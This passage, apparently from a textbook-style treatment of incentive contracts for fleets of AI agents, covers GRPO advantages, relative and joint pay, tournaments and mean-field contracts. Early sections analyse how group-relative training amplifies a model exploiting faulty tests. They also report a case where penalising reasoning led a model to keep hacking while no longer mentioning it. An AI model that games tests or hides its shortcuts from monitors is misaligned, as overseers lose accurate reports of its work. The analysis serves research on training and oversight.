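Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Economists study the same subtraction of peers' results as a way to pay people. Here it is used for learning, and the "peers" are attempts by one policy that differ only by chance.

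Subtracting the mean result removes the effect of task difficulty, a shock common to all attempts, just as comparing any two agents removes the shocks they share. If results have a correlation of 0.9, subtracting the average of seven other attempts leaves about 11% of the original noise variance.

Subtracting the group mean does not change the expected direction of learning. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one, so shifting every reward by the same amount has no effect on the average update. The direction stays the same even though the group mean includes the attempt's own reward. In a group of eight, an attempt's distance from the group mean is exactly 7/8 of its distance from the mean of the other seven, so the expected step is an eighth shorter than it would be if the mean of the other seven were subtracted, and it points the same way.

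Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all the attempts have the same outcome. When four of eight attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a one-point reward gap becomes an advantage gap of 2. When seven succeed, the advantage gap is about 3.

Suppose a programming task has faulty tests that a program can pass without solving the problem. The task is too hard for the model, so honest attempts earn 0, while attempts that exploit the faulty tests earn 1.

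| Exploits among eight attempts | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If the model exploits the flaw in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one exploit. In most of those groups it is the only one and receives the largest possible advantage. Training then reinforces the exploit in the weights that all the copies share, whereas a human worker who finds a loophole may keep it secret. When one copy deviates alone in one round, the copies therefore become more likely to deviate together in the next. If seven of the eight attempts exploit the flaw, the honest one gets an advantage of −2.65. If all eight do, every advantage is zero, just as it would be if all eight had solved the task honestly.

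A faulty test encourages cheating most on tasks that no available model can solve honestly, because an exploit is then the only attempt that earns any reward. If honest attempts always succeeded, they would earn as much as exploits, and GRPO would favour neither.

Removing the subtraction would not help, because all eight exploits would earn a raw reward of 1 and training would reinforce each of them. Detecting the exploits is not enough either. Suppose a checker recognises one of the eight and changes its reward to 0. That attempt now has an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38. Because all eight did the same thing, the push against the exploit in one attempt cancels the pushes towards it in the other seven. If the checker recognises all eight, they all earn 0 and every advantage is zero again. Training by comparison needs at least one attempt that does something else and earns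 more. A policy that always exploits the flaw will not produce one, so the developer has to get it elsewhere, for example from a human demonstration or an earlier version of the model.

In practice, a model rarely behaves the same way every time. If 1% of its attempts are still honest and the checker gives them a higher reward than the exploits, the policy can recover, but at first only about 8% of groups of attempts contain an honest one to learn from. A flawed reward is much easier to correct while the copies still behave differently from one another.

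### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A reward can also go wrong by scoring something the developer did not mean to score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty intended to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well as its solutions.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning by the end of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions had risen by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these measures count the same hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

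The run was small, and Google did not use it in any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report on a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacks, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking. The quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote, and hacking can increase during training for other reasons.

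In terms of the contracting model, the AI could avoid the penalty in two ways. It could stop taking shortcuts, which meant giving up the reward they earned, or it could stop writing about them, which meant giving up almost nothing. The second response is particularly damaging for a principal with a fleet. If she reads the reasoning of a thousand copies to find out whether they cheat, all of them have learned to leave the shortcuts out, so reading more transcripts does little to help. Dragan and Popa cite this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

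### What deployed agents respond to

Once training ends, the reward function no longer changes the weights. The principal can still promise a deployed model a bonus or threaten to replace it, but this works only if the model has learned to act on such statements.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes a way to measure this. A lever is anything that the principal can adjust, such as the agent's thinking time, its permissions or its pay. The incentive elasticity of a lever is

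(% change in return on investment) / (% change in the lever),

with all other levers held fixed. Return on investment is the value of the successfully completed tasks divided by the cost of running the agent. If 25% more thinking time raises the return by 5%, the elasticity is 0.2.

Su also proves that an incentive cannot change an agent's best action if it leaves the agent's options, payoffs and beliefs unchanged. A computing budget that the agent can actually use changes its options, but a bonus promised in the prompt changes at most its beliefs.

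To compare the two, Su ran 240 trials with two language models and 60 tasks of the kind people give to a personal assistant. Motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Allocating resources according to the task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but at 4.8 times the cost, so value per unit of cost fell to about 35% of what it had been. To justify the extra spending, success would have to rise by at least the same factor, which is possible only if the original success rate is no higher than 1/4.8, or about 21%.

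Neither result settles whether the models respond to incentives. If half the runs had used each kind of prompt and about 80% had succeeded, a simple comparison in a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of less than ten percentage points. The extra resources may have helped for reasons unrelated to motivation, because a model that thinks for longer often does better whether or not the extra time acts as a reward. Su's elasticity counts this improvement as a response to an incentive, but an economist would attribute it to a better tool. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to promise extra resources for later tasks in return for good work now, and see whether the current work improves.

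Su's larger experiment is a simulation with the agent's response to incentives programmed in, so it shows what follows from the assumptions. Paying a bonus for every success the agent reported, without verifying it, left the return almost unchanged, at 7.12 instead of 7.09, but the principal's net value fell from 5,269 to −3,166 once the bonuses were counted as cash.

Elasticity, meaning how strongly agents respond to incentives, is easier to measure when the agents are copies. Human workers may care about different things, so a principal learns little about the rest from a trial on a few. Copies share whatever response training has given them, so a trial on a few copies, over a representative range of tasks, is informative about the others. The drawback is that if one copy ignores a bonus, the others probably will too.

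Incentives may work better on the company that supplies the agents, because it has costs and wants money. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a supplier who secretly chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend. Payment per token would encourage it to pad its answers or to substitute a cheaper model, so the principal pays a share b of the value of the output instead. With x tokens, a model reaches an accuracy of

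M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the supplier spends nothing unless b exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that point, it buys tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns, which gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/b). If only one model were available, the principal's best share would be √τ.

The supplier's choice of model complicates this. Suppose a cheap model has M = 60% and τ = 0.04, and a strong one has M = 90% and τ = 0.09. If the principal could insist on the strong model, she would offer a share of 0.30. But at that share the supplier earns more by using the cheap model, and it switches only when its share reaches about 0.416. Her best contract offers just enough to trigger the switch. It leaves her with value equivalent to 41.2 points of accuracy, compared with 44.1 if she could observe the model and 38.4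 if she settled for the cheap one.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their accuracy curves to six pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then had two simple learning programs play the principal and the supplier, each trying options and gradually favouring those that earned the highest rewards. Both came close to the theoretical solution. The experiment shows that a supplier can find its best response by trial and error, but no language model in it read a contract or decided how hard to work.

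The switching point matters more when one supplier runs the whole fleet, because a supplier that applies one rule to every copy switches them all at once. In the example, accuracy jumps from about 54% to 71% as the share passes 0.416, so a principal who sets the share slightly too low gets the cheap model on every task. If there were many suppliers with different costs, they would switch at different shares, and average accuracy would rise gradually.

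## Paying agents relative to one another

Most of the contracts discussed so far reward an agent for its own result, and therefore also for luck it shared with its peers. Relative performance evaluation removes the shared luck by paying the agent for doing better than its peers, but it works less well when some peers are copies of the agent.

### The best weight on peers' results

Take the model with a common shock, x_i = e_i + θ + ε_i, and let the principal pay agent i

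a + b(x_i − w·x̄),

where x̄ is the average result of the other N − 1 agents and w is the weight on it. If the peers' behaviour is fixed, the agent cannot affect x̄, so it still chooses e = b. Only the noise in its pay changes. The common shock now enters with a weight of 1 − w, but x̄ also brings in some of the peers' individual luck. The noise that b multiplies has variance

(1 − w)²Var(θ) + Var(ε)(1 + w²/(N − 1)).

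Raising w removes more of the common shock and adds more of the peers' luck. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

w = (N − 1)ρ/(1 + (N − 2)ρ).

With one peer, the best weight is ρ. As the number of peers grows, it approaches 1 for any positive ρ, which amounts to indexing pay on the whole population. If ρ is zero, the best weight is also zero. Competition has no value of its own in this model, and peers' results matter only as information about the conditions the agent faced.

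The remaining variance replaces V in the linear contract. Suppose the common shock has variance 3 and individual luck has variance 1, so ρ = 0.75, and let r = 1.

| Peers | Best weight w | Remaining variance | Share b | Surplus per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Very many | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

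A single peer provides more than half of the possible gain, and a very large group is as good as observing θ. The weight matters most in small groups. A principal who subtracts one peer's whole result (w = 1) gets a surplus of 0.17 instead of 0.18. If the variance of 4 were all individual luck, the same subtraction would double the noise and reduce the surplus from 0.10 to 0.06. Subtracting the whole average of N − 1 peers reduces noise only if ρ exceeds 1/N.

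*A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) describes a more general result that Holmström published in 1982. Whether the shock adds to every agent's output or multiplies it, the mean output contains all the available information about the shock. The best contract therefore needs only the agent's own output and the mean, so a principal with thousands of agents does not need to compare them in pairs.

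Relative pay seems to break accountants' traditional rule that people should answer only for what they control, since no agent controls its peers' results. Holmström replies that the agent does not control the shock in its own result either, and that anything correlated with the shock can help to remove it. He also notes that removing it can do harm. An oil executive whose pay did not depend on the oil price would have less reason to consider the price when investing, and comparing people who work together can discourage cooperation.

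### Tournaments

The simplest kind of relative pay is a tournament, which rewards agents only for their rank. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that prizes for rank can induce the same efficient effort as pay for output if workers are risk-neutral, and that risk-averse workers sometimes prefer the prizes.

Suppose two agents compete and the winner gets W more than the loser. A little extra effort changes the outcome only if the contest is nearly tied, so each agent works until

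e = W × g(0),

where g(0) is the probability density of a tie when both work equally hard. In the example g(0) is about 0.28, and a prize gap of 3.5 induces the ideal effort of 1. The common shock plays no part because both agents face it. If the principal instead offered a prize for passing a fixed standard, the shock would weaken the link between effort and success, and she would need a prize of about 5.0. For agents that dislike risk, the smaller gap is an advantage.

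Tournaments work less well between unequal agents. If one agent's results are better by 2 points on average, a near tie is only 37% as likely as it is between equal agents, and both agents' incentives fall in proportion. The principal can restore the incentives with a handicap if she knows the difference in ability. The linear scheme does not have this problem, because the salary can offset any fixed difference.

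Green and Stokey compared tournaments with contracts that depend only on an agent's own output. Their agents are identical and dislike risk, and each may have private information about the common shock. Without a common shock, individual contracts are better. For any tournament, the principal can write an individual contract that rewards each level of output with the average value of the prizes it would have won. This keeps the agents' incentives the same but removes the risk from their rivals' luck. Tournaments are better if the common shock varies widely enough, because the best individual contract becomes a flat wage as that variation grows, while the tournament is unaffected. With enough agents, a tournament does as well as the best contract for a principal who can observe the shock, because an agent's rank in a large group is a very accurate measure of its output net of the shock.

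To run a tournament, the principal also does not need to know how the shock varies or what the agents know about it, which helps if the fleet's tasks keep changing. Ranking results may also be cheaper than measuring them. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, find that firms should move from individual to group evaluation as the cost of processing performance data rises, whether the group scheme is a tournament or team pay.

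*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) shows that ranking can even protect against some errors by the judge, using a model with two agents that either succeed or fail. Suppose that each agent succeeds 80% of the time if it works and 50% of the time if it shirks, that working costs it 0.1, and that the principal cannot fine it for failing. A bonus of 0.333 for each success just makes working worthwhile, and costs the principal an average of 0.267 per agent. A tournament that breaks ties with a coin toss is more expensive, because it needs a prize of 0.667, or 0.333 per agent.

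Suppose that when both agents fail, the judge sometimes reports that both succeeded. Individual bonuses then reward failure, but the cost of the tournament stays the same. If the two results have a covariance of 0.05, which is a correlation of 0.31 when both agents work, the tournament becomes cheaper than individual bonuses once the judge reports more than 69% of joint failures as successes, but a principal with a judge that bad would do better to replace it.

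### When the peers share the agent's policy

*Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (Mookherjee, 1984) derives the exact conditions under which individual contracts or tournaments are best. Like the other classic papers, it requires only that the desired efforts form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone.

The linear model can be extended to cover a joint deviation by the agent and some of its peers, although these papers do not include this extension. It assumes a large peer group in which a share κ run the agent's own policy and copy any change in it exactly, though each copy still has its own luck. The other peers keep their effort fixed. The extension also assumes that whoever sets the policy responds to the full effect of a change on each copy's payoff. This assumption fits selection between whole versions of a model, but not training that credits each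 attempt separately.

Under full comparison (w = 1), the part of pay that depends on effort is b(e_i − ē), where ē is the peers' mean effort. If the policy raises e_i by one unit, ē rises by κ, so the agent gains only b(1 − κ). With an effort cost of e²/2, the chosen effort is therefore

e = b(1 − κ).

If every peer is a copy, κ = 1 and the agent exerts no effort, however large b is. If half the peers are copies, effort is half of what the principal would expect.

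She could raise b to compensate, but the agent would then bear more risk. Full comparison with a large group is better than own-result pay only if

κ < 1 − √(1 − ρ),

which in the example means that fewer than half of the peers may be copies. She could also put less weight on the peers. The best weight for a large group is

w = 1 − κ(1 − ρ)/((1 − κ)ρ).

The weight is positive if κ is less than ρ, zero if they are equal, and negative if κ is greater. With a negative weight, the agent earns more when its peers do well, which economists call joint performance evaluation.

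| Share κ of peers that are copies | Effort under full comparison, b = 0.5 | Surplus under full comparison, best b | Best weight w | Surplus with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.005 | −2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | pay for the fleet's average only | 0.13 |

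The surplus is lowest at κ = ρ, where the peers' results are of no use for either comparison or joint pay. It rises slightly above that point, because the fleet's average increasingly reflects the policy's own effort and contains none of the copies' individual luck. But the average still contains the whole common shock, so joint pay reaches only half of the surplus that comparison achieves with independent peers. Risk aversion affects the surplus figures but not the formula for effort.

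The principal can also lower κ by choosing a different peer group. If she buys agents from two suppliers, she can compare each supplier's agents only with the other's. Or she can run a frozen earlier version of the model on the same tasks. This benchmark faces the same hard batches as the fleet but does not shirk when the fleet does. If its results are as noisy as a peer's, one benchmark run raises the surplus to 0.18, compared with 0.13 for joint pay. But she has to pay for the extra run, and the old version becomes a poorer guide to difficulty as the new one learns to handle tasks that were hard before.

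### Standards and prize schedules

In an ordinary tournament, agents that all shirk together still collect all the prize money. An obvious remedy is to award prizes only to agents that also meet an absolute standard. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies this design for risk-neutral agents that act separately and have independent luck. Whatever the prizes, effort is highest when the standard is set at a mode of performance, a result more common than those just above and below it. If very good luck is rare, as under a normal distribution, the whole prize should go to the best performer that meets the standard. If extreme luck is common, all agents that meet the standard should share the prize equally, which removes the competition between them.

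In the running example, equal shares guard against joint shirking better than a single prize does, even though the noise is normal and a single prize is better against agents that act separately. Suppose that a hundred copies each exert an effort of 0.5 and that the standard is 0.5, their most common result. If the best performer takes the whole prize, the principal pays it about 92% of the time when all the copies work and 87% of the time when none do, because in a large fleet some copy is nearly always lucky enough to pass. If each copy gets a fixed share for passing, its chance of being rewarded falls from 50% when all of them work to 40% when none do.

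The standard also makes pay depend on the common shock again. If a batch is harder than average by one standard deviation of θ, only 4% of the copies that work will pass. Sometimes no one meets the standard, as in the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless cars, where the best vehicle covered 7.32 of the 142 miles.

*Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2014) studies informal agreements that hold only because the parties expect to deal with each other again. It finds that a tournament with a threshold is best when the principal can observe individual outputs, and that the threshold should depend on relative performance when those outputs are correlated. Such a threshold can allow for bad conditions. With copies of one model, however, it recreates the original problem, because a threshold that falls when the whole fleet does badly also falls when the whole fleet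 shirks. To adjust the threshold for difficulty, the principal needs a measure of difficulty that the fleet cannot influence, such as the results of an unchanged benchmark model.

The principal may also misjudge the distribution of noise in agents' performance. Drugov and Ryvkin (2026), in *Robust Tournaments*, point out that this is likely when technology changes how work gets done, and give the introduction of AI as an example. A principal who knows the distribution should usually give equal prizes to some number of top performers and nothing to the rest, which concentrates incentives at one rank. Extra effort is most likely to change an agent's prize when the agent is nearly tied with another at that cutoff. If the principal misjudges the noise, she may set the cutoff at a rank where near ties are rare, which weakens the incentive to work harder.

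Drugov and Ryvkin therefore look for the prizes that induce the most effort under the worst possible distribution, given a limit on how spread out the noise can be. These prizes reward every rank except the last. In a very large tournament, an agent that does better than a share z of the others should receive

−ln(1 − z)

times the average prize. The median agent gets 0.69 times the average, an agent at the 90th percentile 2.3 times and one at the 99th percentile 4.6 times. With quadratic effort costs, giving everything to the winner instead can reduce effort in the worst case by up to 35.5% with four agents and 98.9% with ten.

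A principal who has just changed models has good reason to use such a schedule, because she has few results to learn the new distribution from. However, the schedule does not deter joint deviations, because the prize budget is fixed and the fleet as a whole earns the same whether it works or not.

### Joint pay

Joint pay makes the fleet's reward depend on how well all its agents do. The comparison below between joint pay and the alternatives uses Fleckinger and colleagues' model. It has the same two agents as before, again with a covariance of 0.05, and an accurate judge. In each scheme, the bonus is just large enough that an agent gains nothing by shirking while the other works.

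| The agent gets a bonus if | Bonus | Cost to the principal per agent | Agent's payoff if both work | Agent's payoff if both shirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it succeeds | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| it succeeds and the other fails | 1.667 | 0.183 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| both succeed | 0.417 | 0.288 | 0.188 | 0.125 |

Relative pay is the cheapest scheme by almost a third. When both agents face the same conditions and only one succeeds, that is good evidence that the successful agent worked. But Fleckinger and colleagues note that relative pay puts the agents in a prisoner's dilemma. If both shirk, each earns four times as much as if both worked. Joint pay costs 8% more than individual bonuses, but under it two agents that shirk together lose a third of their payoff.

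Joint pay can also fail if the agents decide separately. Once both are shirking, an agent that starts working alone lowers its payoff from 0.125 to 0.088, so training that credits each copy separately could leave a fleet stuck shirking. To make working worthwhile whatever the other agent does, the principal would have to raise the bonus to 0.667, which costs her 0.46 per agent. Selecting between whole versions of a model avoids this expense.

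Relative pay costs the principal little in this example partly because the covariance stays the same whatever the agents do. *Correlation and relative performance evaluation* (Fleckinger, 2012) shows that the common rule "more correlation calls for more competition" can fail without this assumption. When correlation depends on effort, the best scheme generally mixes relative and joint pay. If the principal also cannot charge agents for failure, higher correlation between agents that exert effort tends to favour joint pay.

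Changing when the agents' results are correlated shows why. Suppose they are correlated only when both agents work, perhaps because careful agents find the same correct method while careless ones guess separately. A joint success is then strong evidence of work, and joint pay costs 0.238 per agent. Relative pay costs 1.10, because an agent is almost as likely to be the only one to succeed when it shirks as when it works. If the results are instead correlated only when one agent shirks, perhaps because a careless agent succeeds only on tasks that are easy for everyone, relative pay costs 0.145.

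When both agents work, the principal sees the same results in the original example as in the one where only careful agents are correlated, with both agents succeeding 69% of the time. Yet relative pay is the best scheme in the original example and by far the worst in the other. The principal therefore cannot choose a scheme from the correlation between working agents alone. She also needs to know how a shirking agent's results would relate to a working agent's. This is hard to find out with people, but with AI agents she can run some copies with much less thinking time on the same tasks and compare their results with those of the other copies.

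Joint pay can be worthwhile even if the agents' results are independent. In *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, Kambhampati (2024) considers a principal who knows one way agents can do the job but not what else they could do. The principal chooses the contract with the highest worst-case profit. In one example, an agent that works always succeeds, at a cost of 0.25, and each success is worth 1 to the principal. The agents also have a shortcut, unknown to the principal, that may cost them nothing and succeeds with some lower probability p.

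Suppose the principal pays each agent 0.5 for its own success. Working gives the agent 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and a free shortcut gives it 0.5p, so it takes the shortcut if p is above 0.5. The principal does worst when p is just above 0.5, because each agent then succeeds about half the time and she earns about 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 per agent. No other individual bonus guarantees her more.

Now suppose she pays each agent 0.5 only if both succeed. An agent whose peer works faces the same choice as before, so the worst case is again a p just above 0.5. In that case both agents take the shortcut, and both succeed only a quarter of the time. The expected bonus per agent falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and she earns 0.375. If both agents work, the two contracts cost her the same.

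Kambhampati proves that some joint scheme always guarantees the principal more than the best individual one, even with many agents and many unknown actions. The gain comes from paying the agents less when they do something less productive than the principal intended, not from their helping each other, which the model rules out. This suits copies of one model, which are likely to discover the same shortcuts. But the principal must be able to recognise success. If the shortcut is reward hacking that makes failures look like successes, she pays the joint bonus for those too. Kambhampati also notes that relative pay is best if a common shock makes the agents' results perfectly correlated.

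An agent's pay can also rise with its peers' results for another reason. In *Optimal incentive scheme for ESG disclosure*, Ben Tahar, Possamaï and Tan (2026) study a principal who rewards several agents for the quality of their environmental, social and governance reporting. The agents' signals have independent noise, but all are correlated with the price of a traded asset, such as a carbon credit. Each agent's pay can depend on its own signal, the other agents' signals and the asset price.

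For identical agents and a principal who hardly minds risk, the best contract uses the asset to offset some of the luck in the agent's own signal. The asset price also reflects the luck in the other agents' signals, so the contract gives those signals a small positive weight to cancel it. When the effort cost, the noise variance and the agents' risk aversion are all 1, and the parameter that links the signals to the asset is 0.8, the weights for two agents are 0.65 on the agent's own signal and 0.31 on the other's. With ten agents they are 0.54 and 0.08, and with a hundred they are 0.50 and 0.01. As the group grows, the weight on the peers' signals approaches zero and the weight on the agent's own signal approaches the 1/(1 + rV) of the linear contract. In relative performance evaluation, by contrast, the weight on the peers' average grows with their number, because a larger group gives a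 better measure of the shock they share.

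## Contracts for a very large population of independent agents

As a group of agents grows, the best contract depends less on any single peer, until the principal can ignore individual peers and consider only the population's distribution. Mean-field games model this situation, with each agent responding to the distribution but unable to change it alone. Most work on such contracts assumes that the agents' luck is independent and that they decide separately. Copies of one model often meet neither condition, but the independent case is the benchmark for judging the effects of correlation.

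### Why many agents are harder than infinitely many

When agents affect one another, each agent's best effort depends on the others' efforts, so the principal has to find a Nash equilibrium among all N agents to know what any given contract would earn. Elie, Mastrolia and Possamaï (2018), in *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents*, explain what this involves when the work takes place over time. The equilibrium solves N linked equations, which sometimes have no solution. The principal then has to manage each agent's output so far and the value that agent still expects from its contract, which makes 2N quantities, or 2,000 for 1,000 agents. Since each agent's pay could depend on every agent's output, with 1,000 agents she also has to choose a million sensitivities of pay to output at every moment.

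The problem is also hard to solve by computer. Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* that finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard even with two players, and that choosing the best incentives as well is NP-hard in general.

In a continuum of agents, no single agent affects the population's distribution. If the agents are alike, the principal needs to study only one of them, the representative agent. The others affect this agent only through the distribution, which it takes as given. Because the population consists of agents like this one, the distribution it expects must match the one their actions produce.

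Suppose agents share a pool of computing time, so that a unit of effort yields only 1 − m/2 units of output when average effort is m. Effort e costs e²/2, and the principal pays a share b of output, so the representative agent chooses e = b(1 − m/2). With b = 1, an agent that expects m = 1 chooses 0.5, and one that expects m = 0.5 chooses 0.75, so neither expectation comes true. The only expectation that comes true is the mean-field equilibrium, m = 2/3, which is the solution to m = 1 − m/2.

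The principal takes into account that agents slow each other down, which each agent ignores when choosing its own effort. If she sets the salary so that agents only just accept, she earns m(1 − m/2) − m²/2 = m − m² per agent. This is largest at m = 1/2, which she can achieve by setting the share to b = 2/3. Her profit per agent then rises from 0.22 to 0.25. The agents are playing a mean-field game, while the principal faces a mean-field control problem because her choice of b moves the whole distribution.

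### From a contract to the control of a distribution

Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang, Caines and Malhamé, introduced mean-field games in the 2000s. Elie and colleagues combined them with hidden action in a five-step method.

1. The principal offers a contract. It consists of payments along the way and a final payment, and both can depend on the whole history of the agent's output.
2. She makes a guess about the population, meaning the distribution of outputs and efforts at every moment. The representative agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Let Y be the value it still expects from the contract, net of the effort to come, and let Z be the amount by which Y rises when output comes in one unit higher than expected. The agent works until the cost of a little more effort equals Z times the output it adds. With a cost of e²/2 and output that rises one for one with effort,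 this means e = Z. In the linear contract the same condition was e = b, but Z can change over time.
3. She checks the guess. If all agents behave like the representative one, the distribution they produce must be the one she guessed.
4. She reverses the procedure. Instead of starting with a contract and working out Y and Z, she chooses a starting value for Y that the agent will accept and a rule for Z. She then lets Y move with the agent's output and finally pays whatever amount is worth Y to the agent. Elie and colleagues prove that every admissible contract has this form, so she loses nothing by considering only contracts of this kind.
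5. She chooses the rule for Z that earns her the most. Her problem is now to steer the joint distribution of two variables, output and promised value.

With this reversal, the principal knows what effort each Z induces, so she doesn't have to solve for the agents' best response to each contract she considers. The remaining problem has two variables instead of 2N, but it is still difficult because she controls a distribution, which in general takes infinitely many numbers to describe. Explicit solutions exist only in special cases.

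A contract is admissible only if it leads to at least one equilibrium. If it leads to several, Elie and colleagues let the principal choose among them. They interpret this to mean that the agents cannot select an equilibrium themselves but can check that the effort she recommends belongs to one. A principal who cannot choose may end up in a worse equilibrium than the one she would have chosen.

### A linear-quadratic case

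A simplified version of one of their examples can be solved by hand. Over one unit of time, each agent's output X starts at zero and changes by

dX = (e + βm)dt + σdW,

where e is the agent's current effort, m is the population's average output and σdW is the agent's own luck. The parameter β measures a spillover. Agents that work on the same software project, for example, may progress faster when the rest of the project is in good shape. Effort costs e²/2 per unit of time, everyone is risk-neutral, and the agents' alternative is worth zero.

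1. Let z(t) be the pay for an extra unit of output at time t. The agent chooses e = z(t).
2. The principal pays the agent ∫z(dX − βm dt) − ∫½z²dt. The first integral rewards output after removing the spillover, which the agent did not produce. The second takes back whatever the agent would earn beyond its costs. Expected pay is then ∫½z²dt, which is exactly the cost of the effort.
3. Averaging over the population removes the luck, so average output grows at the rate z + βm. If every agent produces one more unit at time t, average output at the end is higher by exp(β(1 − t)). Final average output is therefore ∫exp(β(1 − t))z(t)dt.
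4. The principal's profit per agent is ∫[exp(β(1 − t))z − ½z²]dt. The best z at each moment is z(t) = exp(β(1 − t)).

With β = 0.5, the pay for an extra unit, z, starts at 1.65 and falls to 1, because early output has the most time to help other agents. The principal's profit is 0.86. If she instead gave each agent its final output in return for a fixed fee, z would be 1 throughout and her profit would be 0.80, because agents would ignore how their output affects the others. Without a spillover, z is always 1 and the profit is 1/2, the ideal surplus of the one-shot model. Letting z vary with an agent's luck would only reduce the profit, since this would raise the average of z² without raising the average of z.

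At the start, an agent is paid more for an extra unit of output than that unit is worth, and the principal recovers the money through the deductions. An agent without wealth could not pay these deductions. This constraint matters less if the "pay" is a training reward, because subtracting the same amount from every agent's reward, as GRPO does with the group mean, does not change the expected direction of learning.

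The size of the noise, σ, has no effect on effort. Elie and colleagues call this unrealistic and attribute it to everyone being risk-neutral. If the agents instead dislike risk, as in the linear contract, the same steps work, but the principal also pays a risk premium of ½rσ²z², and the best z is exp(β(1 − t))/(1 + rσ²). With rσ² = 1, effort and profit are both half as large as under risk neutrality. Other agents' results still enter the contract only through m, which the principal can calculate in advance. This agrees with the formula for relative pay, where the best weight on peers is zero if their luck is independent.

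Elie and colleagues solve a more general model, in which an agent's output can also raise its own growth, average effort can affect each agent's output, and differences between agents' outputs can slow the growth of everyone's output. For the version with spillovers from average output only, they also solve the problem with N agents. The optimal effort is the same for every N, and the distribution of pay approaches that of the continuum as N grows.

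### Why the principal stops minding risk

In that example the principal was risk-neutral from the start. Elie and colleagues justify this assumption informally by beginning with a risk-averse principal and letting the number of agents grow.

Suppose a principal has exponential utility with risk aversion 1, and her profit has variance 4 when one agent does all the work. Her risk premium is then ½ × 4 = 2. If she divides the same work among N agents with independent luck, the variance falls to 4/N, so the premium is 0.02 with 100 agents and 0.002 with 1,000. In the limit, she cares only about her mean profit, provided there is no common shock.

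The argument also depends on dividing a fixed amount of work among the agents. If the principal instead took on N projects of the original size, the variance of her total profit would be 4N, and the premium per agent would stay at 2. So a firm that uses more agents to do more work does not become risk-neutral in this way.

With a finite number of agents, the ordinary law of large numbers shows that the average outcome approaches its expected value as the number grows. A continuum of agents needs a stronger result, that the average equals the expected value exactly. Kenneth Judd's *The Law of Large Numbers with a Continuum of IID Random Variables* (1985) shows that independence alone does not guarantee this, because independent outcomes on a continuum typically vary so irregularly across agents that their average is undefined. Mathematicians can extend the probability model to make the law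 either hold or fail. Yeneng Sun's *The Exact Law of Large Numbers via Fubini Extension and Characterization of Insurable Risks* (2006) provides a richer framework in which the average exists and the exact law holds when almost all pairs of agents are independent.

Mean-field papers usually model a single random agent and treat its probability distribution as the population's. If the agent has a 30% chance of finishing a task, then 30% of the population finishes it. This is justified because the agents are independent.

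### Finite fleets, unequal agents and discrete states

A real fleet is finite, so the principal needs to know whether a contract designed for the continuum works for her. Djete (2023), in *Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, proves under fairly general conditions that the best contracts and the agents' responses to them approach solutions of the continuum problem as the number of agents grows. The principal can also turn an optimal contract for the continuum into one that is approximately optimal for a large finite group.

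Djete lets each agent's pay depend in any way on every other agent's output. He finds that the principal can do almost as well with contracts that use only the distribution of the other agents' outputs, along with the agent's own, so she does not need to know which peer produced which result. The theorem requires that the part of pay that depends on an agent's own output be separate from the part that depends on the others', and that agents can influence the average growth of their output but not its riskiness. In the finite group, both the equilibrium and the agents' willingness to accept the contract hold only approximately.

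Fleets may also contain agents with different roles. Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and Ekren (2026), in *Contracting a Crowd of Heterogeneous Agents*, replace the single spillover β with a function G(i, j), which measures how much agent j's output helps agent i. In their linear-quadratic model, let Q_i(t) be the eventual benefit of an extra unit of output from agent i at time t. It equals 1 at the end, when the output can no longer help anyone, and going back in time it grows at the rate

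(1/N) × the sum over all agents j of G(j, i)Q_j.

The best contract pays agent i exactly Q_i for an extra unit, so its effort is also Q_i.

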